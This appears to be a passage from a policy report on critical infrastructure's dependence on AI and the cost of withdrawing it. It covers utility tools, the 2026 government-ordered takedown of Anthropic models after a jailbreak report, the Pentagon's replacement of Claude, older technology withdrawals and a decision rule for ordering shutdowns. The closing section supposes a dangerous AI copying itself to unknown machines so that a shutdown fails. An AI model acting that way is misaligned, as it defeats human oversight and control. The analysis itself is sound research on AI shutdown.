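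Official figures can blur this difference. According to Utility Dive, the New York order counts as AI any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards goals that people set, which includes forecasting programs much older than chatbots.

### Electricity

Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, notes that the energy industry has used AI for decades but that its use of language models is new. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives control-room staff recommendations in real time. Both uses are advisory, but staff with only seconds to respond may follow a recommendation without checking it.

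Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, announced in September 2026 that it would use Google's WeatherNext 2 to improve its demand forecasts. Its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, told reporters that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can throw off the demand forecast by about 100 megawatts. If that leaves the utility short of power on a very hot or cold day, emergency supplies can cost up to $100,000 an hour.

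The utility previously relied on traditional weather models, which simulate atmospheric physics. A Google executive said these do "a pretty good job" for the first 24 to 48 hours but lose accuracy after that. Google has an interest in the comparison, but even by its account, losing WeatherNext 2 would mean worse forecasts a few days ahead and higher costs. Santee Cooper therefore benefits from WeatherNext 2 but doesn't depend on it, as long as the utility can still get and use the older forecasts.

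WeatherNext 2 is a narrow model, but its maker, Google, also sells general-purpose ones. An order against Google's chatbots wouldn't necessarily affect WeatherNext 2, but an order that closed Google's data centres might. Santee Cooper is also buying several hundred licences for Google's Gemini and plans to let AI agents carry out some processes autonomously. It declined to say which, so outsiders can't tell whether losing the agents would delay paperwork or interrupt something more important.

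The best-documented use of language models is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid. Power companies must ask CAISO before taking a line or generator out of service for maintenance, and its staff check whether the grid can operate without it. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, compare this to airport security, because every request needs checking and a single error can have serious consequences.

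California ISO (CAISO) began piloting Genie, a generative AI tool from the software company OATI, in July 2025, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). Genie looks for anomalies in new requests, finds the relevant procedures and suggests next steps. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that staff tested each of Genie's four AI agents separately, partly because AI systems can make things up.

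Khuhro, an OATI executive, writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that Genie was in daily use by 2026. CAISO coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, and in that role it receives more than 500 generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages. Genie analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work, and they still make the final decisions.

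These figures give a rough upper limit on what CAISO would lose if it removed the tool. Forty hours is five eight-hour shifts, and the actual loss would be smaller because people still review the requests. CAISO would also lose a new display of each area's spare capacity, but staff managed without one before, so the tool is a convenience as long as those staff remain.

The uses that New York's regulators listed are further from the controls. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and finding equipment that may fail. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone images of vegetation, and National Grid has a system that helps free up capacity for large new customers. Utilities could send people to inspect lines and trees instead, though the inspectors would probably cover less ground. Removing these tools might cause damage months later,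 for example if a tree that nobody had noticed fell on a line.

An advisory tool can also matter more on some days than on others. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, invites utilities to test an assistant that answers questions about control-room alarms and identifies the urgent ones. Operators could read the alarms themselves on a quiet afternoon, but they might fall behind during a storm that sets off hundreds. An authority that can choose when to withdraw such a tool should therefore avoid storm season.

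There is less public evidence of AI in direct control of a grid. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a controller that researchers tested in simulation and then on real inverters and batteries connected to a simulated grid rather than the live one. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents AI agents that run planning studies for transmission operators, with human oversight, as "a first step".

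*A-CPES* (2026) goes further, arguing that automation has never taken over the full cycle of work in running an energy system, which includes deciding which problem to solve, finding out why a problem has no workable solution, and turning a solution into a safe sequence of switching orders. Existing AI does single jobs within that cycle. The paper proposes handing the whole cycle to AI agents, which would move a grid from the top of the table towards the bottom.

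Much of the grid's fast control is already automatic, but it doesn't need AI and would keep working if every AI model were shut down. For example, the equipment that disconnected the faulty line in Virginia in 2024 responded to electrical measurements according to fixed settings.

### Communications, water, health and finance

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) states that AI agents manage complex tasks in nearly every critical infrastructure sector, including telecommunications, banking, healthcare and emergency response, but does not describe how far staff depend on them. The report also puts AI adoption among American infrastructure operators at 60%, citing a news article about AI for cybersecurity. That figure is weak evidence of reliance, because an operator may use AI to detect hackers but not to run its pumps or telephone exchanges.

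In telecommunications, much of the automation is older than today's AI. Mobile networks have long adjusted radio settings and moved calls between masts automatically, often by fixed rules. Networks that now use machine learning to choose the settings could probably return to those rules if they lost it. Calls would still connect, but service might worsen at busy times. The effects of losing AI that detects faults or attacks would appear more slowly, as problems went unnoticed for longer.

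A water utility relies less on AI if its staff can still run the plant by hand. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran disabled industrial controllers at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced the system into manual operation. The controllers were not AI, but a utility that lost an AI scheduler would also need staff who could run the plant manually.

Small utilities may rely on AI less than large ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a project to protect operators with little money for cybersecurity, describes them as "unlikely to deploy AI-powered defenses". They may still unknowingly buy billing or control software that contains AI.

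Hospitals use AI to help read scans, write notes and find abnormal tissue during examinations. A doctor can usually examine the patient without it, so most of these uses are advisory. Ambulance dispatch leaves less time for a fallback. If the software fails and it only recommended which ambulance to send, a dispatcher can choose one from a map, but callers may have to wait if the software also answered some of the calls and the dispatch centre cut its staff as a result.

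Banks have used neural networks to score card payments for fraud since the 1990s. This is closed-loop AI, because the score can block a payment before any person sees it. No bank has enough staff to check every payment by hand, so a bank that lost its model would have to use simpler rules, which would let through more fraud or block more honest customers.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and found that 75% used AI. Of the uses firms reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Firms rated 62% of the uses as low in importance to the business and 16% as high. General-purpose foundation models accounted for 17% of uses.

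Three-quarters of firms in the survey used AI, but fewer than one use in six was highly important, and the survey did not establish how many of those important uses had a working fallback. The share of firms using AI is therefore a poor measure of dependence. The survey is now two years old, and the shares have probably changed a great deal.

### The Carnegie Endowment's warning

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a year-long study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes critical infrastructure sectors' reliance on AI for their core operations as deep and growing quickly. It says AI is "becoming essential" to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks.

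The Californian case supports the claim about speed, since Genie went from a pilot to daily use in about a year. It doesn't show that the grid would stop without the tool. Operators can start using an AI system in their core work well before they lose the ability to do that work without it.

Pendleton and colleagues also argue that the dependence runs both ways, because AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. This is true of whole sectors, but a shutdown concerns particular components. Genie runs in OATI's own data centres and cannot work without electricity. The grid relies on Genie only partly, because if Genie stopped, CAISO's staff would go back to checking requests themselves and the grid could still supply those data centres.

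In Parshani and colleagues' cascade model, a failure in one network spreads only to components of the other that cannot work without the first. None of the electricity deployments described here makes a substation or generator unable to work without AI, but a closed-loop controller without a backup would.

The study's most important claim for decommissioning is that AI will become harder to remove over time. Pendleton and colleagues expect it to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in or reverse course. They also expect going back to become difficult and "prohibitively costly" as models change and operators build them into more systems, so they want operators and governments to adopt their recommended safeguards now.

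They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. In both cases, each new connection can make sense for the individual utility, so the whole sector can become dependent without anyone deciding that it should. But the warning is a forecast, and testing it would require figures on staffing, practice in manual operation and the condition of older equipment, as well as a count of AI deployments.

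Pendleton and colleagues also contrast a bank, where a faulty model might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, with a power or water utility, where a faulty AI-enabled control system could interrupt supply. The contrast is less clear when authorities remove the AI altogether. A bank without a fraud model would have millions of payments to check, while a water utility with a trained night shift might lose very little.

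### What regulators count

New York's order requiring utilities to disclose their AI use is one of the first of its kind in the United States. Utilities must report twice a year on how they use AI and whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Regulators also asked for each company's AI policies and procedures. The first reports were due within 60 days, by mid-November.

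An inventory of a utility's AI uses will help separate old forecasting programs from new language models. To plan a shutdown, officials would also need to know which company supplies the underlying model, which service would stop without it and how soon, and whether anyone has recently practised using the fallback. Even a full inventory might not include this information.

An inventory can also miss what Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI, which is AI that staff use without approval or documentation. For example, an engineer may come to rely on a public chatbot to help diagnose faulty pumps, but the utility's report would not include the chatbot.

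The US government's count of its own AI systems comes closer to measuring reliance. American Security Project reports more than 440 "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is the main basis for a decision with significant effects on citizens or national security. These uses resemble the second row of the table, where staff routinely follow the AI. But the count covers only federal agencies, and private companies own most American infrastructure.

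Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. For each service that supports a critical function, the firm must record how easily it could replace the service and what would happen if the service ended. The register lists suppliers and services, so it may not show that two suppliers have built their products on the same AI model.

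There appears to be no public register of which essential services would fail without a particular AI model. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, there is not even a map of the American AI sector's assets, because the government has not formally recognised the sector as critical infrastructure. The group campaigns for that recognition, so it has a reason to emphasise the lack of a map.

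The Institute for Security and Technology is mapping how the country's critical functions depend on one another and plans to publish the map after its project ends on 10 December 2026. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* describes an analysis of how vendors are adding AI to the software that monitors and controls grids. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that officials use AI to model how critical systems depend on each other. These officials should keep copies of the results that they can read without AI.

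### Indirect reliance

A service can depend on AI that its own staff never use. Suppose a company uses an AI model to write the control software for Ostley's pumps. The finished program keeps running the pumps after the model is gone, but it may be harder to repair. The company's programmers can still fix it by hand, though more slowly, if they understand the code. But if they have always asked the model to explain and change it, the utility may wait weeks for a repair that once took an hour.

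Withdrawing AI used for cyber-defence could also cause harm that appears only later. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, warns that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. It recommends wider use of AI to defend these systems. If operators follow that advice and authorities later withdraw the models, attackers may keep using copies that nobody can recall. The withdrawal would then make a successful attack more likely, much as removing AI that helps to stop cascading failures makes a blackout more likely.

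Shared suppliers can turn many small dependencies into one large one. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain broadly, to include training data, model weights, cloud providers and update channels. Ostley's water utility and hospital might buy software from different companies that both send requests to the same model.

In the British survey, three companies accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that financial firms named, and three accounted for 73% of the cloud suppliers. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that frontier AI companies and computing power are also concentrated in the United States. An American shutdown order could therefore interrupt services in countries whose governments had no part in the decision.

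Concentration does less harm if customers can switch to another model, as they do in ordinary retirements. But if the authorities consider a whole class of models dangerous, a shutdown order may also cover the obvious replacements. Some grid operators can run open-weight models on their own machines, an option discussed by the panel Khuhro describes. They could keep their service running if the supplier withdrew the model, but the authorities would have more copies to find if the model itself were dangerous.

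### Losing the people who can work without AI

A fallback to human staff works only as well as their skills allow, and those skills can fade while the AI does the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. Doctors there still carried out some examinations without it.

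The researchers compared 1,443 of these unassisted examinations from the three months before and the three months after the AI was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so other changes, such as in the patients or the doctors' workload, may have caused part of the fall. Spotting growths on a screen is also unlike scheduling pumps or approving maintenance. But if the AI was responsible, even experienced staff can lose some of their ability within months, and a hospital that switched off the system would get worse results than before it installed it.

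Services can also lose skills when experienced people leave. According to an EPRI researcher cited by Khuhro, grid operators now face more data and scenarios, often with less experience handling unfamiliar conditions. AI helps inexperienced staff cope, which makes it more useful and harder to remove.

CAISO's maintenance reviews show how a grid operator could come to depend on an AI it adopted for convenience. Suppose an operator with the same workload needs 40 hours of analysis a day and, after several years with the AI, employs only two reviewers. Without the AI, they could do 16 hours of analysis by working eight hours each, or 40% of what is needed. The operator would have to delay most maintenance or approve it with less checking, and either would gradually make the grid less reliable. Hiring three more reviewers would not solve the problem immediately, because someone would first have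 to teach them a job that few people still did by hand.

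## What has happened when embedded technology had to be withdrawn?

The US government ordered two withdrawals of AI in 2026. Under one order, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took its two newest models offline in about 90 minutes. Under the other, the Defense Department needed about seven months to stop using Claude. In both cases, other AI models could take over much of the work, so neither tested whether an organisation could manage without AI. The cases of some older technologies come closer to testing this, because no substitute was ready when they were due to be removed.

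### Two models offline in 90 minutes

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

Anthropic received an export-control order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Outlook Business reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time,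 so it cut off everyone. Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

The government wanted to cut off some of Anthropic's users, but the company could only cut off all of them. The shared hall H2 in the worked network posed the same problem.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. DW quotes Anthropic describing them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". The commerce secretary reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in over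 99% of cases. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that existing rules for stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged, conditional reopening.

Nobody appears to have documented a successful attack or a service failure caused by defenders losing the models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports warnings that the order could weaken American defences. The chief executive of Nozomi Networks, which sells security for industrial systems, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers, who probably have frontier models already. These were predictions made within days of the order. When Mythos 5 partly returned, Axios wrote that its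 loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but gave no example.

Other specialists thought infrastructure operators had lost little. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports that security experts had already been telling operators of industrial systems they didn't need Mythos. Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models, including rivals', could identify the same vulnerabilities Fable had found in the jailbreak report. The company was contesting the order, so it had an interest in that result.

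The episode is weak evidence that AI is easy to remove. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short a time for a utility to rewrite its procedures around it or let experienced staff go. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could usually return to the one they had used the week before.

The defenders most used to this kind of model may have kept access to it. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco kept access to an older version, Mythos Preview. heise online also reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access, but Outlook Business says it had only been invited to join the programme.

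The order does show that a company running a model on its own service can withdraw it from a very large number of customers in an evening.

### Seven months to replace Claude at the Pentagon

The US military had used Claude for much longer. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. By early 2026 Claude was summarising intelligence reports during the war with Iran, and military developers were writing software with Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir, a defence software company, had built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which armed forces use for intelligence analysis and targeting. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that Claude was not connected to anything that could act in the physical world, such as a weapon.

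Anthropic wanted its contracts to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Defense Department insisted on "all lawful purposes". On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out, according to Fortune (2026). The dispute was over terms of use, and the military kept using Claude in the meantime. Officials could hardly have allowed six months if they had thought Claude was about to cause a disaster.

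The deadline soon slipped. Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have been 27 August. On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which meant by 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a second, almost identical memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. Each level of the hierarchy then seems to have needed time to write its own plan. The Air Force did not issue its order, less than a page long, until 21 May.

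The March memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists". Any unit that asked for one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. An expert quoted in The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) saw the exemptions as a sign of how hard it is for suppliers to certify that they have removed a company from their entire supply chain. There appears to be no public count of the exemptions Davies granted.

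Contractors had to find where Claude was used before they could remove it. Breaking Defense notes that software companies often build on each other's products, so a user may not know that an application relies on Anthropic. Even compiling an accurate inventory could be complex.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. Replacing what people had built around the old one was slower. According to Air Force Times (2026), Maven contained instructions and automated workflows made with Anthropic's coding tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Others delayed, expecting the two sides to settle. In mid-March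 a senior official said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

The court cases gave people another reason to wait, because for most of the phase-out a contractor that removed Claude thoroughly risked having to put it back. A court ruled against the department in late August (Deutscher, 2026, *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models*), and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The cases were separate because the department had acted under two different laws.

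The work nevertheless finished close to the final deadline. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the move was complete and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites the BBC, says the department had stopped using Claude by early October and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained it. Palantir's chief technology officer said there was no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

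Seven months is much shorter than Saunders estimated, so the people who expected the worst in March were probably too pessimistic. But the reports of a smooth transition come from interested parties. Michael led the department's negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar credits Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models. The department does not appear to have published what the change cost.

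Some of the disruption may also come later. Kahn told Scientific American that staff learn a model's typical mistakes through months of use. After a switch, they may keep checking for the old model's errors and miss the new one's.

The department replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Going without AI altogether would have required many more planners, judging by Sankar's figures. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, while one person with AI can do it in four hours. With 40-hour weeks, the older method took 4,000 hours of work. Planning at that rate every day without AI would require about 500 planners working eight-hour shifts. Sankar sells the software, so he may overstate its benefit, but even a tenth of that number would be hard to find and train in seven months.

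### Revoking certificates that a government relied on

In 2011 the Dutch government had to withdraw digital certificates issued by DigiNotar, a small Dutch company, after a hacker broke into the company that summer and issued false ones. Digital certificates let a browser check that it has reached a genuine website. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated for the government, counted at least 531 false certificates. Somebody used a false certificate for Google to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 internet users, nearly all in Iran.

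DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July but did not disclose it. When the news came out at the end of August, browser makers began removing the company from their lists of trusted certificate issuers. But DigiNotar had also issued certificates for Dutch government services, including the national login system, DigiD. If every browser rejected them at once, people trying to use those services would see security warnings instead. Automatic data exchanges between government computers could also fail, because there would be no user to click past the warning.

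The Dutch government therefore asked for an exception. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said on 2 September that its first update had continued to trust the government's certificates because Dutch officials had believed they were safe. The officials changed their minds after an audit, and Mozilla withdrew the exception after a few days. Early on 3 September, the interior minister announced that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar and was taking over its operations. Microsoft blocked the company's certificates worldwide on 6 September but, at the government's request, delayed the automatic update in the Netherlands for a week so that agencies could replace their certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt that month.

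Microsoft could delay the update in one country, but Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from the rest. The delay kept Dutch services running but left Dutch users of Microsoft's software exposed to false certificates for a week longer than everyone else. Because other companies sold equivalent certificates, about a week was enough for much of the replacement work. An agency that needed new equipment would have had to request a much longer delay.

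### Waiting for a substitute

American rural phone companies had bought equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap. A law signed in March 2020 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, to set up a programme that would pay smaller carriers to remove and replace this equipment. Each carrier had one year from its first payment to finish and could ask for six-month extensions.

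The FCC first estimated the cost at about $1.8 billion, based on a 2020 survey of carriers, and Congress provided $1.9 billion. Carriers then applied for $5.6 billion, of which the FCC accepted $4.98 billion as reasonable. It could pay the smaller carriers only 39.5% of their approved costs, and many asked for more time.

In May 2024 the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned Congress that some carriers might have to shut down all or part of their networks, which could leave some areas without a provider. Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion that December, almost five years after passing the law. Meanwhile, equipment that the government considered a national security threat was still carrying calls. Ericsson, Nokia and other companies made similar equipment throughout this period, but crews had to install it on towers across remote country while customers kept using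 the network.

Power stations can be harder to replace because the substitute may not exist yet. In April 2023 Talen Energy gave notice that it would close Brandon Shores, a coal-fired power station near Baltimore, on 1 June 2025. PJM, the regional grid operator, found that closing it on time would overload lines and destabilise the voltage in the area. New transmission lines would solve the problem but would not be ready until about the end of 2028. Under a settlement that federal regulators approved in May 2025, Talen will keep the station available until 31 May 2029 and receive about $145 million a year.

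Brandon Shores is a protected component in the network model's sense, although its protection has an end date. Two years' notice is long for a software company, but it was less than half the time the grid needed. Talen wanted to close the plant for its own reasons. If the authorities had wanted it closed because it was dangerous, they would still have had to wait for the lines or risk blackouts in Baltimore.

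An official can also claim that a plant is essential when others disagree. On 23 May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the US energy secretary ordered it to stay available because of an emergency shortage of power. The chair of Michigan's utility regulator replied that no such emergency existed. The Energy Department renewed the order in August and November, and the plant's owner put the net cost at about $80 million by the end of September. The fact that a plant stays open therefore does not prove that the grid needs it. Future claims that a service cannot do without its AI call for the same caution, particularly if the person making the claim would prefer to keep the AI.

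### Finding the people who depend on a phone line

In 2017 BT, Britain's largest phone company, said it would retire the analogue telephone network by the end of 2025. The equipment was old and spare parts were becoming scarce. Most households would hardly notice the change to digital lines, which carry calls over broadband. It would matter more to the roughly 1.8 million people in the UK who used telecare alarms, often a pendant that an elderly person presses after a fall to call a monitoring centre.

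Many of these alarms relied on features of the old lines that nobody had designed for alarms. An analogue line carries electricity from the telephone exchange, so it keeps working in a power cut. A digital line stops working in one unless the customer has a battery, and the regulator, Ofcom, asks companies to provide only an hour of backup for customers who depend on their landline. Some older alarms also send tones that a digital connection can distort.

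The phone companies often did not know which customers had telecare alarms, because people usually get them from a council, a housing association or a specialist firm. In late 2023, Virgin Media told Ofcom about serious incidents in which alarms had failed after customers moved to digital lines. The government intervened that December, and the main phone companies agreed not to move customers against their will until better protections were in place. In May 2024, BT postponed the final switch-off to 31 January 2027. Ofcom fined Virgin Media £23.8 million in December 2025, partly for disconnecting telecare users who had not responded to its messages.

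Phone companies had eight years to prepare, and digital alarms were on sale for much of that time. The obstacle was the lack of a list of what depended on the old technology. There also appears to be no public list of the essential services that rely on a particular AI model.

### What slowed the withdrawals

| Withdrawal | Who decided on it | Time planned and taken | Substitute | Reported cost | Concessions |
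|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | About 90 minutes, then back within 19 days | Older and rival models | No published figure | Early return for selected US organisations |
| DigiNotar certificates | Browser makers and the Dutch government | Immediate removal planned, days to weeks taken | Other companies' certificates | DigiNotar's bankruptcy | A short exemption and a week's delay |
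| Claude in the US military | US government | Six months planned, about seven taken | Rival models | No published figure | A later deadline and possible exemptions |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | Congress and the FCC | A year per carrier planned, longer for many | Other makers' equipment | $4.98 billion | Extensions |
| Brandon Shores | Its owner | Two years planned, about six now expected | Transmission lines not yet built | About $145 million a year | Four more years of operation |
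| Analogue phone lines in the UK | Phone companies | Eight years planned, over nine now expected | Digital lines and alarms | No single figure | A pause and a 13-month delay |

In the software cases, stopping the old technology was easy. Anthropic did it in an evening, and browser makers did it with an update. Most of the delay came from the work users had to do afterward, such as rebuilding Maven's workflows or fitting new radios to towers. A shutdown plan that covers only turning the technology off therefore leaves out most of the time and money required.

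The length of the delay depended more on how quickly a substitute could be put in place than on how important the service was. The Dutch national login mattered to millions of people, but an agency could install a new certificate in hours once it had one. Baltimore has to wait years because a transmission line takes that long to build. If this holds for AI, a bank or hospital that can send its requests to another company's model could switch fairly quickly, even if it uses AI all day. One that has to recruit and train people to do the work by hand would face a longer delay, closer to Baltimore's.

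Exemptions mostly went to the users whom the withdrawal would have hurt most. The Dutch government kept its certificates a little longer, and military units could apply to keep Claude, but only for critical work. This is a reasonable way to limit harm from the withdrawal, but it leaves the technology in place where a failure would matter most. If a dangerous AI were withdrawn this way, ordinary offices might lose it on the first day while it stayed in use on the power grid. The Dutch case suggests that authorities will end such an exemption once they believe the danger has reached the exempted system, at least when a replacement is days away.

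### Withdrawals that caused less trouble

These older cases are well documented because they went badly or cost a lot. Quiet withdrawals, such as AI companies' routine retirements of old models, lead to no parliamentary inquiries and few news stories, so the sample probably makes removal look harder than it usually is.

Far more of the web relied on Symantec, another certificate company, than had ever relied on DigiNotar. Google's engineers estimated that Symantec had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015. After finding repeated failures in how Symantec checked its customers, Google announced in 2017 that its Chrome browser would stop trusting the company's certificates in stages, ending in October 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, which issued replacements. The web kept working. Website owners had over a year to replace their certificates,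 and nobody had to install new hardware.

Even so, Mozilla postponed its own final step in October 2018 because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still had old Symantec certificates. After a year of warnings, over 10,000 sites had not made a simple change. Long notice makes a withdrawal much easier, but it does not reach everyone.

The order against Claude resembles an earlier one against software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 30 days to find the software and 90 days to start removing it. That November, a department official told Congress that about 15% of the agencies that had reported had found any. There is little public record of services failing as a result. Antivirus programs do much the same job, and agencies rarely build their own procedures around a particular one, whereas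 the military had built procedures around Claude.

Perez's study of AI incidents also gives little sign that dependence is a common obstacle. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm. According to their classifications, nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the incidents. Where a stop had been possible, Perez found that either the legal authority or the technical capacity to carry it out was missing. But AI systems that essential services rely on may be rare among those incidents, so the study offers little evidence about systems used by a grid operator or an ambulance service.

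The records may also leave out the hardest cases. If officials decide that too much depends on a technology to withdraw it, they may never issue an order, and then there will be no missed deadline to report.

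## When would the damage from a shutdown stop authorities from ordering one?

Authorities have good reason to order a shutdown when they expect it to prevent more harm than it causes. They usually have to decide before they know whether the AI system is dangerous, so they weigh a fairly certain harm against a possible loss. A simple decision rule uses four quantities: q, the probability that the system is dangerous; L, the loss it will cause if it is dangerous and keeps running; r, the chance that a shutdown prevents that loss; and C, the harm the shutdown causes, including collateral damage.

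Leaving the system on has an expected loss of qL. Shutting it down causes damage C and still leaves an expected loss of q(1 − r)L, because the attempt may fail. Shutting it down is better when qrL > C, or equivalently when q > C/(rL).

Suppose L is 200 and the shutdown is certain to work. In the example network, closing both server halls causes damage of 40 while emergency dispatch shares one of them, so officials must be more than 20% sure of the danger to justify a shutdown. Once dispatch has moved out, the damage falls to 10 and the threshold falls to 5%. Sharing facilities with essential services therefore raises the standard of evidence for a shutdown.

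The damage can also rule out a shutdown completely. If C is greater than rL, the order does more harm than good even when officials are certain that the system is dangerous. Cutting the power in the same network causes damage of 105, because the hospital loses its supply too. If that cut has only a 50% chance of working, perhaps because copies of the AI are running elsewhere, rL is 100 and no amount of evidence that the AI is dangerous would justify the cut.

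The chance of success also depends on what the AI has already done. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that other people and systems may have acted on its output before anyone switches it off. For example, switching off an AI does not recall faulty maintenance instructions it has already sent to fifty utilities.

Suppose the authorities also had a weaker measure, restricting the AI's network access, which would cause damage of 10 and have a 50% chance of ending the danger. Closing the halls would cause damage of 40 and certainly end it. If they can choose only one, restricting access is best when q is between 10% and 30%, and closing the halls is best above 30%. Having the weaker measure lets them act at a lower q, but raises the q needed to justify a full shutdown from 20% to 30%.

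### Waiting, false alarms and other people's costs

Officials can often investigate before they decide. If a week-long test could show for certain whether the system is dangerous, waiting for the result would avoid needlessly shutting down a safe system, but would let a dangerous one do further damage, d, during that week. If a shutdown would still work after the test, acting immediately is better only when q is greater than C/(C + d).

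| Damage during the week | Certainty needed to act now if C is 40 | Certainty needed to act now if C is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 50% |
| 60 | 40% | 14% |

Expected damage gives officials a reason to delay a shutdown as well as to refuse one. Delay is riskier if the AI might copy itself to unknown machines in the meantime, because the shutdown could then fail. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher warns that officials may be unable to verify a danger quickly, and that some losses of control could happen faster than people can decide what to do.

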